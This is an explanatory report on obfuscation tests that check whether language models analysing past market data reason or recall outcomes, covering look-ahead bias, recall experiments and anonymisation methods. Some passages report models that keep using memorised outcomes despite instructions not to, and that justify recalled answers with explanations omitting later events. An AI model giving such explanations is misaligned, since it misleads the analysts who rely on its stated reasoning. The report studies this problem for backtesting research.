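# Obfuscation tests for telling memory from reasoning when language models analyse past market data

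## Backtests, training cutoffs and the three sources of a correct answer

An obfuscation test checks whether a language model analysing past market data is reasoning or relying on memory. The tester takes a question about a past trading day or company report, removes the company's name, the date and other identifying details, and sees whether the model still answers correctly. Testers do this because language models learn from text written after the events they analyse. A model that in 2026 "predicts" what a share did in 2020 may be reasoning from the evidence it was given or reproducing an outcome that newspapers reported years ago.

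Most of this analysis is done through backtests, which try a forecasting or trading method on past data as if the later outcomes were unknown. For example, someone with a rule for buying shares on good news might apply it to the news from 2010 to 2020, using each day's prices, and then calculate how much money it would have made or lost.

A return is the change in price over a period divided by the price at its start. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a period of 63 trading days, about three months, so their formula is (p(t+63) − p(t)) / p(t), and a share that goes from $50 to $53 returns 6%. A sentiment score is a label or number for how favourable a text is to a company. The simplest strategies use a model to label each headline positive, negative or neutral, then buy after a positive label and sell after a negative one.

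The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above what a safe deposit would have paid, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary. Over long periods, broad stock indices have annual Sharpe ratios well below 1; *DatedGPT* (2026) reports 3.20 for a small language model trading on news headlines. Alpha is what a strategy earns beyond a benchmark, such as holding the index. Regan and Xie (2025), in *Inferring Latent Market Forces*, also subtract trading costs, which they put at 5 basis points (0.05 per cent) a trade.

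### What a model learns from, and until when

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each word or word-piece that could come next. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters until those probabilities fit an enormous body of text. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, was trained on public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then trained further to make it an assistant.

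Such a collection contains both the announcement of an event and later accounts of its consequences. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Kodak, which on 28 July 2020 announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Its shares rose by as much as 318% during the next day's trading, and the press covered the episode for months. The training text of any large model since then almost certainly includes both the announcement and the rise. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company, the ticker and the date, it put nearly all its probability on "up".

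The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. It divides a backtest's data into data from before the cutoff, where the model may already have learned the outcome, and data from after it, where it cannot have. But a model may not have a single well-defined cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive, from a "training data cutoff", which covers the whole range of the training text. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from text through July 2025 but is most reliable only through January 2025.

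Independent measurements do not always match the training cutoffs that developers declare. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) put 1,713 questions about news events to a range of models to find the dates at which answer quality dropped. GPT-4o had a single drop at the end of October 2023, in line with the cutoff OpenAI gives. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, almost a year before the declared date. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with middling answers in between. Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable either, as Grok-4 gave November 2023, which was a year too early.

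A model's knowledge of a subject often stops well before its advertised cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) traces part of this mismatch to the way developers assemble training text. Duplicates of old pages slip through the filters, and a recent web crawl can consist largely of older material. A backtester, however, needs to rule out any knowledge of the test period, and should therefore go by the latest date on which any training text could have been written, because one article is enough to reveal an outcome. A measured cutoff can also be too early, because developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and a refusal is hard to tell from ignorance.

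### Look-ahead bias in the data and in the model

Look-ahead bias is the use in a backtest of information that was not available on the date being simulated. In its older form, the bias comes from the input data, as when an analyst forecasting from third-quarter figures accidentally includes a fourth-quarter one. A careful audit of the inputs will find this kind of error.

A language model can have look-ahead bias even when its inputs contain no later information, because its parameters were trained on later text. Li and colleagues call this *parametric* look-ahead bias and note that audits of the data pipeline cannot detect it. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) defines it exactly. Let Q be a question that contains only information available at time t. Let θ be the parameters of the actual model, trained on its full training data, and θ(t) the parameters that the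 same training procedure would have produced from text up to time t alone. The task has look-ahead bias if the model answers Q differently with θ than with θ(t).

Nobody has θ(t) for most commercial models, so users generally cannot run the comparison in the definition. As a rule of thumb, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting a name or a reported figure passes this test because the answer would stay the same. Forecasting fails, and so do many tasks that look like plain reading, such as judging a text's tone or listing its important risks.

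Lopez-Lira and colleagues define look-ahead bias more broadly than some others in the literature. They count any case where later information in the training data changes a model's answer, even for the worse. *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis* (Somoza, Didisheim and Fraschini, 2025) uses the term when such information inflates the model's performance. The broader definition is safer for a backtest, which is meant to find out what the method would have done at the time.

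### Recall, background knowledge and inference

A correct answer about the past can come from three sources. *Recall* means producing the answer from stored knowledge of the particular outcome, company or period. *Background knowledge* consists of general rules and mechanisms, learned in training, that apply across cases. *Inference* means deriving the answer from the data in the prompt, with or without background knowledge.

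Regan and Xie give an example in which all three sources lead to the same answer. Suppose a model receives option data for 27 January 2021 on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The model is asked whether dealers' trading is likely to enlarge the market's swings, and it answers yes.

The model may have recalled the answer. That week, small investors were driving up shares of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, against hedge funds that had bet on a fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Stocks have their worst day since October as Big Tech sinks* (2021) reported that on that Wednesday the S&P 500 fell 2.6%, the VIX (a gauge of expected volatility) jumped more than 60% and GameStop's share price more than doubled. Fortune (2021) reported that losses on GameStop might be pushing fund managers to sell their other holdings. A model trained on this coverage can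 answer "yes, large swings" from the date alone, without using any option prices.

The model may instead have applied a textbook rule. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share (a call) or sell it (a put) at a fixed price. Dealers who sell options usually avoid betting on the market's direction by holding an offsetting position in the shares. The size of that position depends on the option's delta, which measures how much the option's value moves with the share price. Gamma is the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves. Dealers who are "short gamma" have to buy more as prices rise and sell more as prices fall, and Sowiński (2023), in *The risks from hidden leverage in short-term equity options*, warns that this can feed short-term price moves. Dealers who are "long gamma" trade against the move and, according to the Risk.net article *Gamma zero*, dampen volatility.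 Regan and Xie are right that short gamma amplifies moves, but they describe short-gamma dealers as selling into rallies and buying dips, which is what long-gamma dealers do. To apply the rule, the model needs only the sign of the dealers' gamma from the prompt.

Or the model may have worked through the numbers. Regan and Xie add up the gamma of all the fund's options as

GEX = Σ Γᵢ × OIᵢ × 100 × S²

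where Γᵢ is the gamma of the options at strike price i, OIᵢ the number of open contracts, 100 the shares per contract and S the fund's price; calls count as positive and puts as negative. Say the total is −$20 billion, a figure invented for illustration. By this formula a 1% fall in the fund obliges dealers to sell about 1% of that amount, or $200 million of shares, and the model can set this against the amount that normally changes hands in a day. The answer now depends on the data, and a total of +$20 billion would have reversed it.

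This kind of inference relies heavily on background knowledge, because the figures alone don't show that dealers hedge. Using such knowledge is legitimate, since human analysts also draw on what they learned from textbooks. The problem for a backtest is recall, which can be hard to spot when the model gives a plausible explanation. A model can answer "yes" because of the date and then justify the answer with a paragraph about hedging.

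A model may also recall claims that are still disputed. Many accounts of GameStop describe a "gamma squeeze", in which customers' option trades force dealers to buy shares, the price rises, and the dealers have to buy more. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, found no evidence of one. Joshua Mitts and five co-authors replied in *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the staff's reasoning was faulty and that option hedging made up a large volume of the trading. Either way, the dispute concerns options on GameStop, so a model that explains SPY's option data with a gamma squeeze is probably recalling the story from the news.

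Li and colleagues separate memory of what a share did on a given date from a standing belief about the company, such as that Nvidia is a strong firm. They treat the standing belief as legitimate reasoning that a correction should leave alone. This seems too generous when the simulated date is 2012, because much of the text behind Nvidia's present reputation was written later. The belief can therefore reflect hindsight even if it doesn't include the share price on any particular day.

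### Two hard cases

Some general rules come from a later period than the one a backtest simulates. For example, a recent model's training data will include the rule that heavy trading in options that expire the same day can amplify swings within the day. These options can have very high gamma, so dealers may have to adjust their positions fast. But S&P 500 options expired only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays until the exchange added Tuesday expiries on 18 April 2022 and Thursday expiries on 11 May. Same-day trading then rose sharply, and Sowiński reports that by late 2023 it made up more than half of all option volume on the index.

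The underlying mathematics was available long before 2022, but the attention to it and the habit of looking there first came later. A model that applies the rule to January 2021 without recalling anything about that month is using background knowledge. It still has look-ahead bias under the definition of Lopez-Lira and colleagues if a model trained only on text up to January 2021 would have answered differently. The two classifications are separate because one concerns the kind of knowledge behind an answer and the other concerns when that knowledge became available. Whether the later rule does any harm depends on the purpose of the trial. Someone testing whether the model can reason about hedging loses little, but someone estimating what the strategy would have earned in January 2021 has given it an advantage that no trader had.

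The other hard case comes from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who imagine a model scoring the sentiment of a 2007 article on housing. The best label might be "optimistic" for a model trained on text up to that year, but "negative" for one whose training text includes the 2008 crisis. A real example is *The economic outlook*, Federal Reserve chairman Bernanke's (2007) testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 28 March 2007. He said the impact of the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) "seems likely to be contained". A year later, at another hearing of the committee, Senator Schumer told him that it "has not been contained". A reader who knows what followed sees Bernanke's statement as a sign of trouble to come.

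Hindsight changes only the weight the model gives to particular words here. Its answer states no outcome and need not reproduce any fact about 2008. This still counts as recall under the definitions above, because the shift comes from stored knowledge of the period, but a quiz on dates and prices would never catch it. The negative label doesn't prove that recall occurred, because Bernanke also reported rising delinquencies and expressed serious doubt about lending standards. An attentive reader in March 2007 could have called the testimony negative from its contents alone.

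### What depends on the difference

Investment firms use backtests to decide where to put money, so Li and colleagues warn that results inflated by undetected bias lead to misallocated capital and losses in live trading. *DatedGPT* estimates this inflation. Its developers trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found that models whose training text covered the outcome period gained a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Live traders can't earn that premium, because no text yet reports the outcomes they are trying to predict.

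The natural remedy is to test models only on data from after their training cutoff, but Li and colleagues consider that period too short to support reliable conclusions about long-run performance. Researchers are therefore tempted to keep using older data and are interested in methods that might make it safe to use.

Research findings are vulnerable in the same way, and sometimes less likely to be corrected. A mistaken claim that language models can forecast returns from headlines will fail when someone tests it on new headlines, but a claim about what investors could have inferred from public statements in 2007 concerns a closed period, so no future trading loss will reveal an error in it.

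## How much market history models can recite, and why accuracy cannot settle the question

The most direct way to test whether a model remembers an outcome is to ask for it without providing anything to reason from. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. They asked, for example, for the S&P 500's closing value on a given date, and the model had to return a number and a confidence between 0 and 100. The dates ran from January 1990 to February 2025, so the last 17 months fell after the cutoff. For those months, the researchers falsely told the model that its training data ran through the end of 2025, presumably to discourage refusals.

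### Economic figures and index levels

The table gives the average size of GPT-4o's errors, in percentage points for the first four rows and as a percentage of the true value for the others.

| Quantity | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Monthly change in US jobs (from October 2014) | 0.00% | 97% |
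| VIX (from October 2014) | 0.34% | 21% |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.9% |

The row on jobs is the most striking. For 108 months in a row, GPT-4o gave the first published figure for the monthly change in US jobs with an average error that rounds to zero. This change is notoriously hard to predict, and no forecasting method could be that accurate.

After the cutoff, the error for unemployment is only 0.26 points, but the rate moves slowly, so a model that knows roughly where it stood in 2023 will not be far off a year later. The S&P 500 errors have a similar origin. Almost all of them were too low, as one would expect if the model's guesses stayed near the 2023 level while the market rose.

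Lopez-Lira and colleagues also highlight that GPT-4o correctly placed GDP growth above or below 2.5% in 96% of quarters before the cutoff and 40% after it. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, reports that the 40% is two of five quarters. The model got the direction of change right in all five. With so few quarters, the sizes of the errors are better evidence than this percentage.

For the S&P 500, GPT-4o gave a level on the correct side of the previous day's close on 80.6% of days before the cutoff and 45.7% after it. The index rose on about 54% of all days. In a variant of the test, the model did much better on recent years. Its error for the 1990s was 1.39%, and it got the direction right on 59% of days. For 2016 to 2023, the error was 0.03% and the direction was right on 98% of days, so the answers nearly reproduced the record. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide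 to accuracy, since its correlation with the size of the error was only −0.14.

### Headlines and single companies

A backtest prompt is more likely to contain a day's news than a direct question about an index level. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o each day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, about nine per set, and asked when they had appeared. For headlines from before the cutoff, it named the right year for 98.5% of the sets, the right month for 90.4% and the exact day for 47.0%. For later headlines, the figures were 28.8%, 20.7% and 7.9%, and the average error grew from under 10 days to 414.

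The researchers also asked for the S&P 500's close on the next trading day. They report average errors of 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after it, but the units are probably wrong, because a model that misdated the later headlines by 457 days on average could hardly have estimated the index to within 0.22%. If the figures are fractions, the errors are 1% and 22%, which fits the other results.

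GPT-4o's recall of share prices is much more accurate for large companies than for small ones. The researchers sorted companies into five size groups, drew 50 from each group every year and asked for month-end prices. From 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 15.2% for the smallest companies and 3.2% for the largest. The model got the direction of the monthly change right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than chance. Errors were larger for earlier years, and over the whole period since 1990 the model declined to answer more than a third of the questions about the smallest companies. This is probably because the press writes more about large companies and the web holds more text about recent years. Backtests on small companies therefore seem less exposed to remembered prices, at least those that this kind of question can reveal.

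The largest technology companies are an odd exception. GPT-4o's error was 0.4% for Meta but 27% for Microsoft and 36% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the training text contains less about the early years of long-listed companies. Share splits may also be part of the explanation, because charts usually restate all earlier prices on the new basis after a split. Apple split its shares four times during the test period and Meta never did, and nearly all of GPT-4o's errors for Apple were underestimates. This pattern would appear if the model recalled restated prices and the researchers compared them with the prices at the time.

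When the prompt included the two previous month-end prices, the error fell to 5.9% for Apple, to 4.6% for Microsoft and from 24% to 8.8% for Nvidia. Lopez-Lira and colleagues infer from this that a bare question understates what the model has stored, because a few cues bring out more of it. But the errors also fell after the cutoff, where the model had no memory to draw on, because the last price is a good guess at the next one. Microsoft's error there fell from 19% to 2.8%, and the S&P 500's fell from 16.9% to 0.64% when the prompt included the two previous days' closes.

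Directional accuracy is a better check, since repeating the last price does not reveal which way the market will move. For the S&P 500 before the cutoff, the extra prices left directional accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.8%. For the broad sample of companies, it rose to about 74% in every size group, but it was also about 74% after the cutoff. Nobody can predict the monthly direction of unseen share prices that reliably, so something in the scoring probably produced the number. The same researchers also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on the S&P 500, where the extra prices reduced directional accuracy before the cutoff from 60.6% to 52.3%. Most of the apparent jump in recall therefore looks like extrapolation.

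### Memory in embeddings

Some researchers use a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents a text's meaning, as inputs to an ordinary regression instead of asking the model questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested these embeddings. They wrote sentences that named an indicator and a date but stopped just before the figure, and turned them into embeddings with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They then fitted a regression to five years of embeddings at a time and used it to predict the next value. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual inflation, compared with 0.33 for a plain five-year average. For unemployment, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.39.

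The researchers read this as memorisation, but their own placebo test makes that doubtful. Embeddings of the date alone, with no mention of inflation or unemployment, did almost as well (0.88 and 0.92). The method failed altogether for GDP growth, which varies sharply from quarter to quarter. A simpler explanation fits all these results. If neighbouring dates have similar embeddings, the regression will largely repeat the latest values, which works for any series that changes slowly. The researchers could have tested this by using the previous month's value as the baseline instead of a five-year average.

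Further evidence comes from software that reconstructs a text from its embedding. The software recovered sentences giving the true S&P 500 level for a date more often than sentences pairing a real level with a random date (74% against 50% in the best setting). This difference largely disappeared when the software used a wider search.

### Newer models

Tests from 2026 also find memory in GPT-4o's successors, though they measure different things. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a ticker and the dates around an earnings announcement, and asked whether the share would beat the S&P 500. The model was right for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. This memory is much weaker than GPT-4o's memory of index levels, perhaps because newspapers rarely print a share's two-day return relative to the market. The announcements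 before and after the cutoff also come from different market periods, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) used 1,300 questions that had resolved in 2023 and 2024 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. It told Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to use their memory of the event if they had one, and to support it with details. A correct outcome with sound details scored 1, a correct outcome with wrong details 0.5 and a wrong outcome 0. Averages by model and subject ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, and elections and economics were among the highest-scoring subjects. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week late. In other cases a model claimed to remember an event but gave the wrong outcome, so memory can also produce wrong answers.

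### Telling a model to forget

Many backtesters try to solve the problem with an instruction, such as "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this approach by giving GPT-4o a false cutoff at the end of 2010 and asking it for quarterly GDP growth. They put the cutoff in the system message (standing text that a developer sets before the conversation), in the user's message next to the question, or in both. The results for 2011 to 2023 were as follows.

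| Place of the false cutoff | Average error (points) | Correct side of 2.5% | Answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | 0.05 | 98% | 50 | 1 |
| User's message | 0.61 | 67% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 0.59 | 69% | 13 | 38 |

For the years up to 2010, which the false cutoff did not exclude, the model was on the correct side 98% to 99% of the time in every version.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues present the 98% in the first row as proof that the model disregards an instruction to ignore later information. But their system message contained no such instruction. It stated a knowledge cutoff of December 2010 and a current date of October 2023, and asked the model to answer to the best of its recollection. The user's message did contain one ("please restrict your knowledge pool to the end of 2010"), and then the model mostly refused, which was reasonable because the question asked for a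 published figure that did not exist in 2010. The few answers it still gave were closer to the truth than its answers for dates beyond its real cutoff (an error of about 0.6 points against 0.95), which hints at some leakage. However, those few answers covered fewer than 20 quarters, and the model's refusals determined which ones. False cutoffs in 2005 and 2015 gave similar results.

Another of their tests is closer to what backtesters do. When asking GPT-4o for each day's S&P 500 close, the user's message told it not to use any knowledge from after the previous day. The model refused only 42 of about 8,500 requests. With the instruction, its error rose from 0.61% to 0.81%, and the share of correct directions fell from 80.6% to 69.6%. For dates after the model's real cutoff, that share was 42.2% under the same instruction. The instruction therefore had some effect, but the model kept most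 of the advantage it got from memory.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found something similar in nine models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. (They are not the Li and Wang of *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*.) They used 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, one group resolved before every model's cutoff and the other after. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a model's probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Without any instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap on average. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where press coverage is heaviest.

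Models trained for step-by-step reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score), although they forecast well on questions whose outcomes they could not have known. When the researchers had the models write out their reasoning, the advantage remained even though 98.8% of the reasoning-trained models' explanations didn't mention later events. A backtester therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to confirm that it used only information from before the cutoff.

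Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, adopt this conclusion without retesting it. They argue that prompting a model to "pretend not to know" cannot replace a real boundary, so their framework admits a question only if the simulated forecasting date falls on or after the cutoff of the model being tested. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Xin Gao and others that prompted cutoffs only partly suppress later facts. To address this, it collects forecasts of economic figures before the figures are released.

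### The argument that accuracy proves nothing

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even if an instruction worked perfectly, nobody could tell from the model's answers. In statistics, a quantity is "identified" if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. They set out to prove that a model's forecasting ability before its cutoff is not identified.

The backtester wants the answer that θ(t), the counterfactual model trained only on text up to date t, would give to a question Q. Instead, the backtester gets the answer of the actual model θ, perhaps with an added instruction P.

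For some tasks the difference is harmless. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task *future-invariant* if θ and θ(t) give the same answer to it, and *future-variant* if it has look-ahead bias. Counting the words in a report or detecting its language is very likely future-invariant. Deciding which companies' reports are similar in an economically meaningful way is not, because later events may have shown which similarities mattered. The classification depends on the model and the question, so even extraction can go wrong if a model fills in a figure from memory instead of taking it from the report.

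The next premise is that an instruction changes only the model's output and leaves its parameters as they are. The proof treats the model with the instruction as a different model without one, and assumes nothing about how that model relates to θ(t). It also assumes that for every possible answer, some setting of the parameters produces it, which is hard to dispute for a large neural network and a short list of answers.

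Suppose a backtester asks a model whether American GDP will shrink in the last quarter of 2008, tells it to use nothing later than September, and gets the answer "yes". The same model, given the same instruction, could produce that "yes" whether θ(t) would have answered "yes" or "no". The same holds if the observed answer is "no". Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore conclude that the output provides "zero information" about what θ(t) would have answered.

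A right or wrong answer could come from either forecasting or recall. A model that wrongly answers "no" may have tried to forecast and failed. It may also have drawn on stored knowledge of what economists believed in September 2008 and reproduced their mistake. Or it may simply have misremembered the outcome, an error that Bhaskara and colleagues found. Trying several instructions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each. Training the model to forget doesn't help either, because its answers alone cannot show whether the information is gone or the model has only learned to withhold it.

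### Does "zero information" follow?

The proof is valid, but it reaches its strong conclusion by allowing θ(t) to give any answer, whatever θ is like. In reality the two models would share a design, a training procedure and all the text up to date t. By the same reasoning, a patient's recovery after taking a drug provides no information about the drug, because nobody can observe the same patient without it. Medical researchers address this problem by comparing groups of patients and assuming that the groups are alike. Lopez-Lira and colleagues do say that their result holds without additional assumptions, but they rely on one themselves when they treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign that instructions fail, because that inference requires some idea of how well an honest forecaster could do.

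A small calculation shows how much such assumptions can achieve. Suppose recall settles a share r of a model's answers, always correctly, and the model answers the remaining questions as θ(t) would, with accuracy s. The accuracy the backtester observes is then

a = r + (1 − r)s

If accuracy a is 80%, the model may be using no memory and have 80% skill. It may also recall the outcome in 60% of cases and guess the rest with 50% accuracy, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 is also 0.8. Accuracy alone can't settle which is true, and adding more questions doesn't help, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. But the equation can be rearranged as s = (a − r)/(1 − r), so evidence about the recall rate r from another source narrows the range of possible values for skill s. For example, if the model recalls at least 40% of the answers, its skill is at most 67%.

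A direct recall test cannot establish r because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress, it gives only a lower bound on memory. A correct answer shows that the model has stored the outcome, but a model that fails to produce it with one prompt may still do so with another. In their false-cutoff test, for example, GPT-4o refused to give GDP growth for 32 quarters when the cutoff was in the user's message. When the cutoff was in the system message, it gave nearly all of those figures, to within 0.05 points on average.

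Under the rule, a failed recall test can still be evidence that the model has not stored the outcome. Suppose there is a one in two chance that a model has stored an outcome, and a test would reveal a stored outcome four times out of five. A failed test then lowers the chance that the outcome is stored to one in six. Several failures with different wordings lower it further. The weak point in this calculation is the test's success rate, which nobody knows for the outcomes that matter.

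The other limit is that a model may not use what it has stored. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "forecast" the S&P 500's close and supplied the two previous closes, it got the direction right on only 48.5% of days before its cutoff. When they supplied the same two prices but asked for the close plainly, it was right on 80.8%. This supports the lower-bound rule, because the forecasting prompt alone would have revealed no memory. But that prompt is also the one most like a real backtest, and the stored values seem not to have influenced the direction the model gave. A recall test measures what a model can reproduce on request, so its result can be much larger than r, the share of answers that recall actually settles.

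Poor results can also be informative. If memory never makes a forecast worse, observed accuracy is an upper limit on skill, so a model that scores 52% on data from before its cutoff has little skill. This assumption may be wrong, since models sometimes recall outcomes incorrectly or understate what they have memorised, but researchers can test it.

Li and colleagues show that, with a few assumptions, accuracy scores can provide evidence of leaked knowledge. They compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which resolved before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have known, the two were about equally good, with GPT-5.1 slightly ahead (0.21 against 0.23). Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, not at a common date. Human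 forecasters found the older and newer questions about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Together these comparisons make it very likely that DeepSeek's advantage came from leaked knowledge, and they give a rough idea of its size. But the estimate is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether the model recalled or worked out any particular answer. The comparisons also depend on results from after a cutoff, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that there are often too few of these to reveal a difference.

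Obfuscation is meant to control r directly. If hiding names and dates reduced r to zero and left s unchanged, accuracy on the obfuscated task would equal s. Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept this in principle, provided that the obfuscated task is future-invariant and the model still does better than a baseline.

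## How an obfuscation test is built and what it is meant to prove

An obfuscation test starts with a task whose outcome is already known, such as judging whether a headline from 2019 was good or bad news for a company's shares. The tester makes two versions of each input, one named and one obfuscated, and gives both to the same model with the same instructions and settings. The tester then scores the answers against what happened and calculates accuracy separately for the named and obfuscated inputs. The tester also asks a model to guess the company and date from the obfuscated inputs, because the comparison means little if a model can still identify them.

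In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) ran an early version of this comparison. They gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, about 311,000 headlines and asked whether each was good news, bad news or uncertain. A simulated strategy traded on the answers. They then replaced the company's name in the headlines and repeated both steps. They had set the randomness of the model's answers to zero, so a difference between the two runs should come from the names rather than chance.

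### The techniques, from weakest to strongest

This invented notice shows what each technique removes and what it leaves behind:

> Tarnbrook Boats (TRNB) said on 29 October 2020 that third-quarter sales rose 40% to $84 million from $60 million a year earlier, as families stuck at home in the pandemic bought its Heron canoe. Chief executive Ruth Odell warned that a fire at the Duluth plant would cut fourth-quarter sales by about $12 million.

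The simplest technique is string replacement, in which a program searches for known names and replaces them. Glasserman and Lin compared each stretch of a headline with the company's official name and replaced close matches with "Blahblahblah". They also searched for shortened names, initials such as IBM, and up to 20 products per company from a public Google database. The notice would begin "Blahblahblah (Blahblahblah) said on 29 October 2020" and mention a "Blahblahblah canoe". The date, the chief executive, the plant and all the figures would remain, and a model could identify the company from any of them.

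The program has the same weakness with real headlines. In one about a merger between the chipmakers AMD and Xilinx, it hid AMD but left Xilinx. In another, it hid Microsoft and Xbox but left "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game. In the larger of the two company samples, 22% of the headlines contained nothing for the program to replace and went into both runs unchanged, which reduces any difference between the runs.

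Entity recognition doesn't need a list. The software labels names, places, dates and amounts by category, and a program swaps each for a numbered placeholder. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, use the same placeholder for an entity throughout a text, so a reader can still follow who did what. Applied only to organisations, people, products and places, the technique might give:

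> ORG_1 (ORG_2) said on 29 October 2020 that third-quarter sales rose 40% to $84 million from $60 million a year earlier, as families stuck at home in the pandemic bought its PRODUCT_1 canoe. Chief executive PERSON_1 warned that a fire at the PLACE_1 plant would cut fourth-quarter sales by about $12 million.

The software may not match a ticker to the company's name, so here it counts two organisations. It can also remove too much. In an Apple earnings call that Wu and colleagues reproduce, it misclassified "annual" as a date and turned "annual report" into "DATE_2 report". Glasserman and Lin had tried an earlier version of this approach and dropped it because it missed companies and deleted important words.

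Two variants address these problems. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), which scores share analysts' reports, has a language model pick out the passages to hide and then checks them against the original text. It hides the analyst's target price as well as the company, because the target would reveal the answer the study is looking for. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces each name with a similar one from another text. The result reads naturally, but it distorts the meaning somewhat and could make a model recall the wrong company.

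The full version of Wu and colleagues' method replaces dates and amounts too, so that sales merely "rose PERCENT_1 to MONEY_1". The direction survives but the size is gone. Relative dates and rescaled numbers are gentler. Relative dates count from the day of the notice, and rescaling divides every sum of money by the same constant, here $600,000:

> On day 0, ORG_1 (ORG_2) said that sales in the latest quarter rose 40% to 140 from 100 a year earlier, as families stuck at home in the pandemic bought its PRODUCT_1 canoe. Chief executive PERSON_1 warned that a fire at the PLACE_1 plant would cut next quarter's sales by about 20.

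A model can still calculate that the fire will cost about a seventh of the latest quarter's sales, but it can't infer that the company is small or that the quarter fell in summer, when canoes sell best. The mention of the pandemic still shows roughly when the notice was written, and the 40% rise can be searched for because rescaling doesn't change percentages.

Hidden numbers can also be calculated from other numbers in the prompt. In the trading prompts of *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li and colleagues replaced Tesla with "company 1" but left the date. The prompts also give the cash, the number of shares held and the value of the portfolio. Once the portfolio holds shares, subtracting the cash from the value and dividing by the number of shares gives the share price, and few companies had that exact price on that date.

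### Entity neutering

Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic (2025), in *Entity Neutering*, made the identity check part of the obfuscation itself. Wu and colleagues implemented their method as a loop:

1. A language model masks the text. It receives the company's name, ticker and industry so that it knows what to hide, and it has to replace every identifier, including all dates and numbers, with a neutral stand-in.
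2. A separate model tries to identify the company and the date. The text fails if the guessed name closely matches the real one or the guessed date is within seven days.
3. If the text fails, the first model paraphrases it, changing the sentence structure and any distinctive phrases.
4. The separate model tries again. Another failure starts a new round with sterner instructions.

After three rounds, the procedure keeps the last version even if the separate model can still identify it. The masked notice might read:

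> Company_1 (ticker_1) said on date_1 that time_1 sales rose number_a to number_b from number_c in time_2, as families stuck at home in event_1 bought its product_1. name_1 warned that a fire at the location_1 plant would cut time_3 sales by about number_d.

Suppose the separate model still names Tarnbrook because the fire was widely reported. The paraphrase might be:

> Company_1 reported higher sales than a year before, helped by household demand during event_1. Its leader expects an accident at one site to reduce sales in the coming period.

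This still combines good news about the last quarter with bad news about the next, but it doesn't show whether the company will lose a seventh of its sales or half of them, which matters a great deal for the share price.

A text can pass the loop and still contain clues. The masking instructions require the industry to stay hidden, but a correct guess of the industry doesn't count as a failure. In the Apple example, the model replaced "SEC" with "the regulatory body" but left "Form 10-K", the annual report that American listed companies file. The result also depends on which model does the guessing, so a text that passes with a small model may fail with a larger one.

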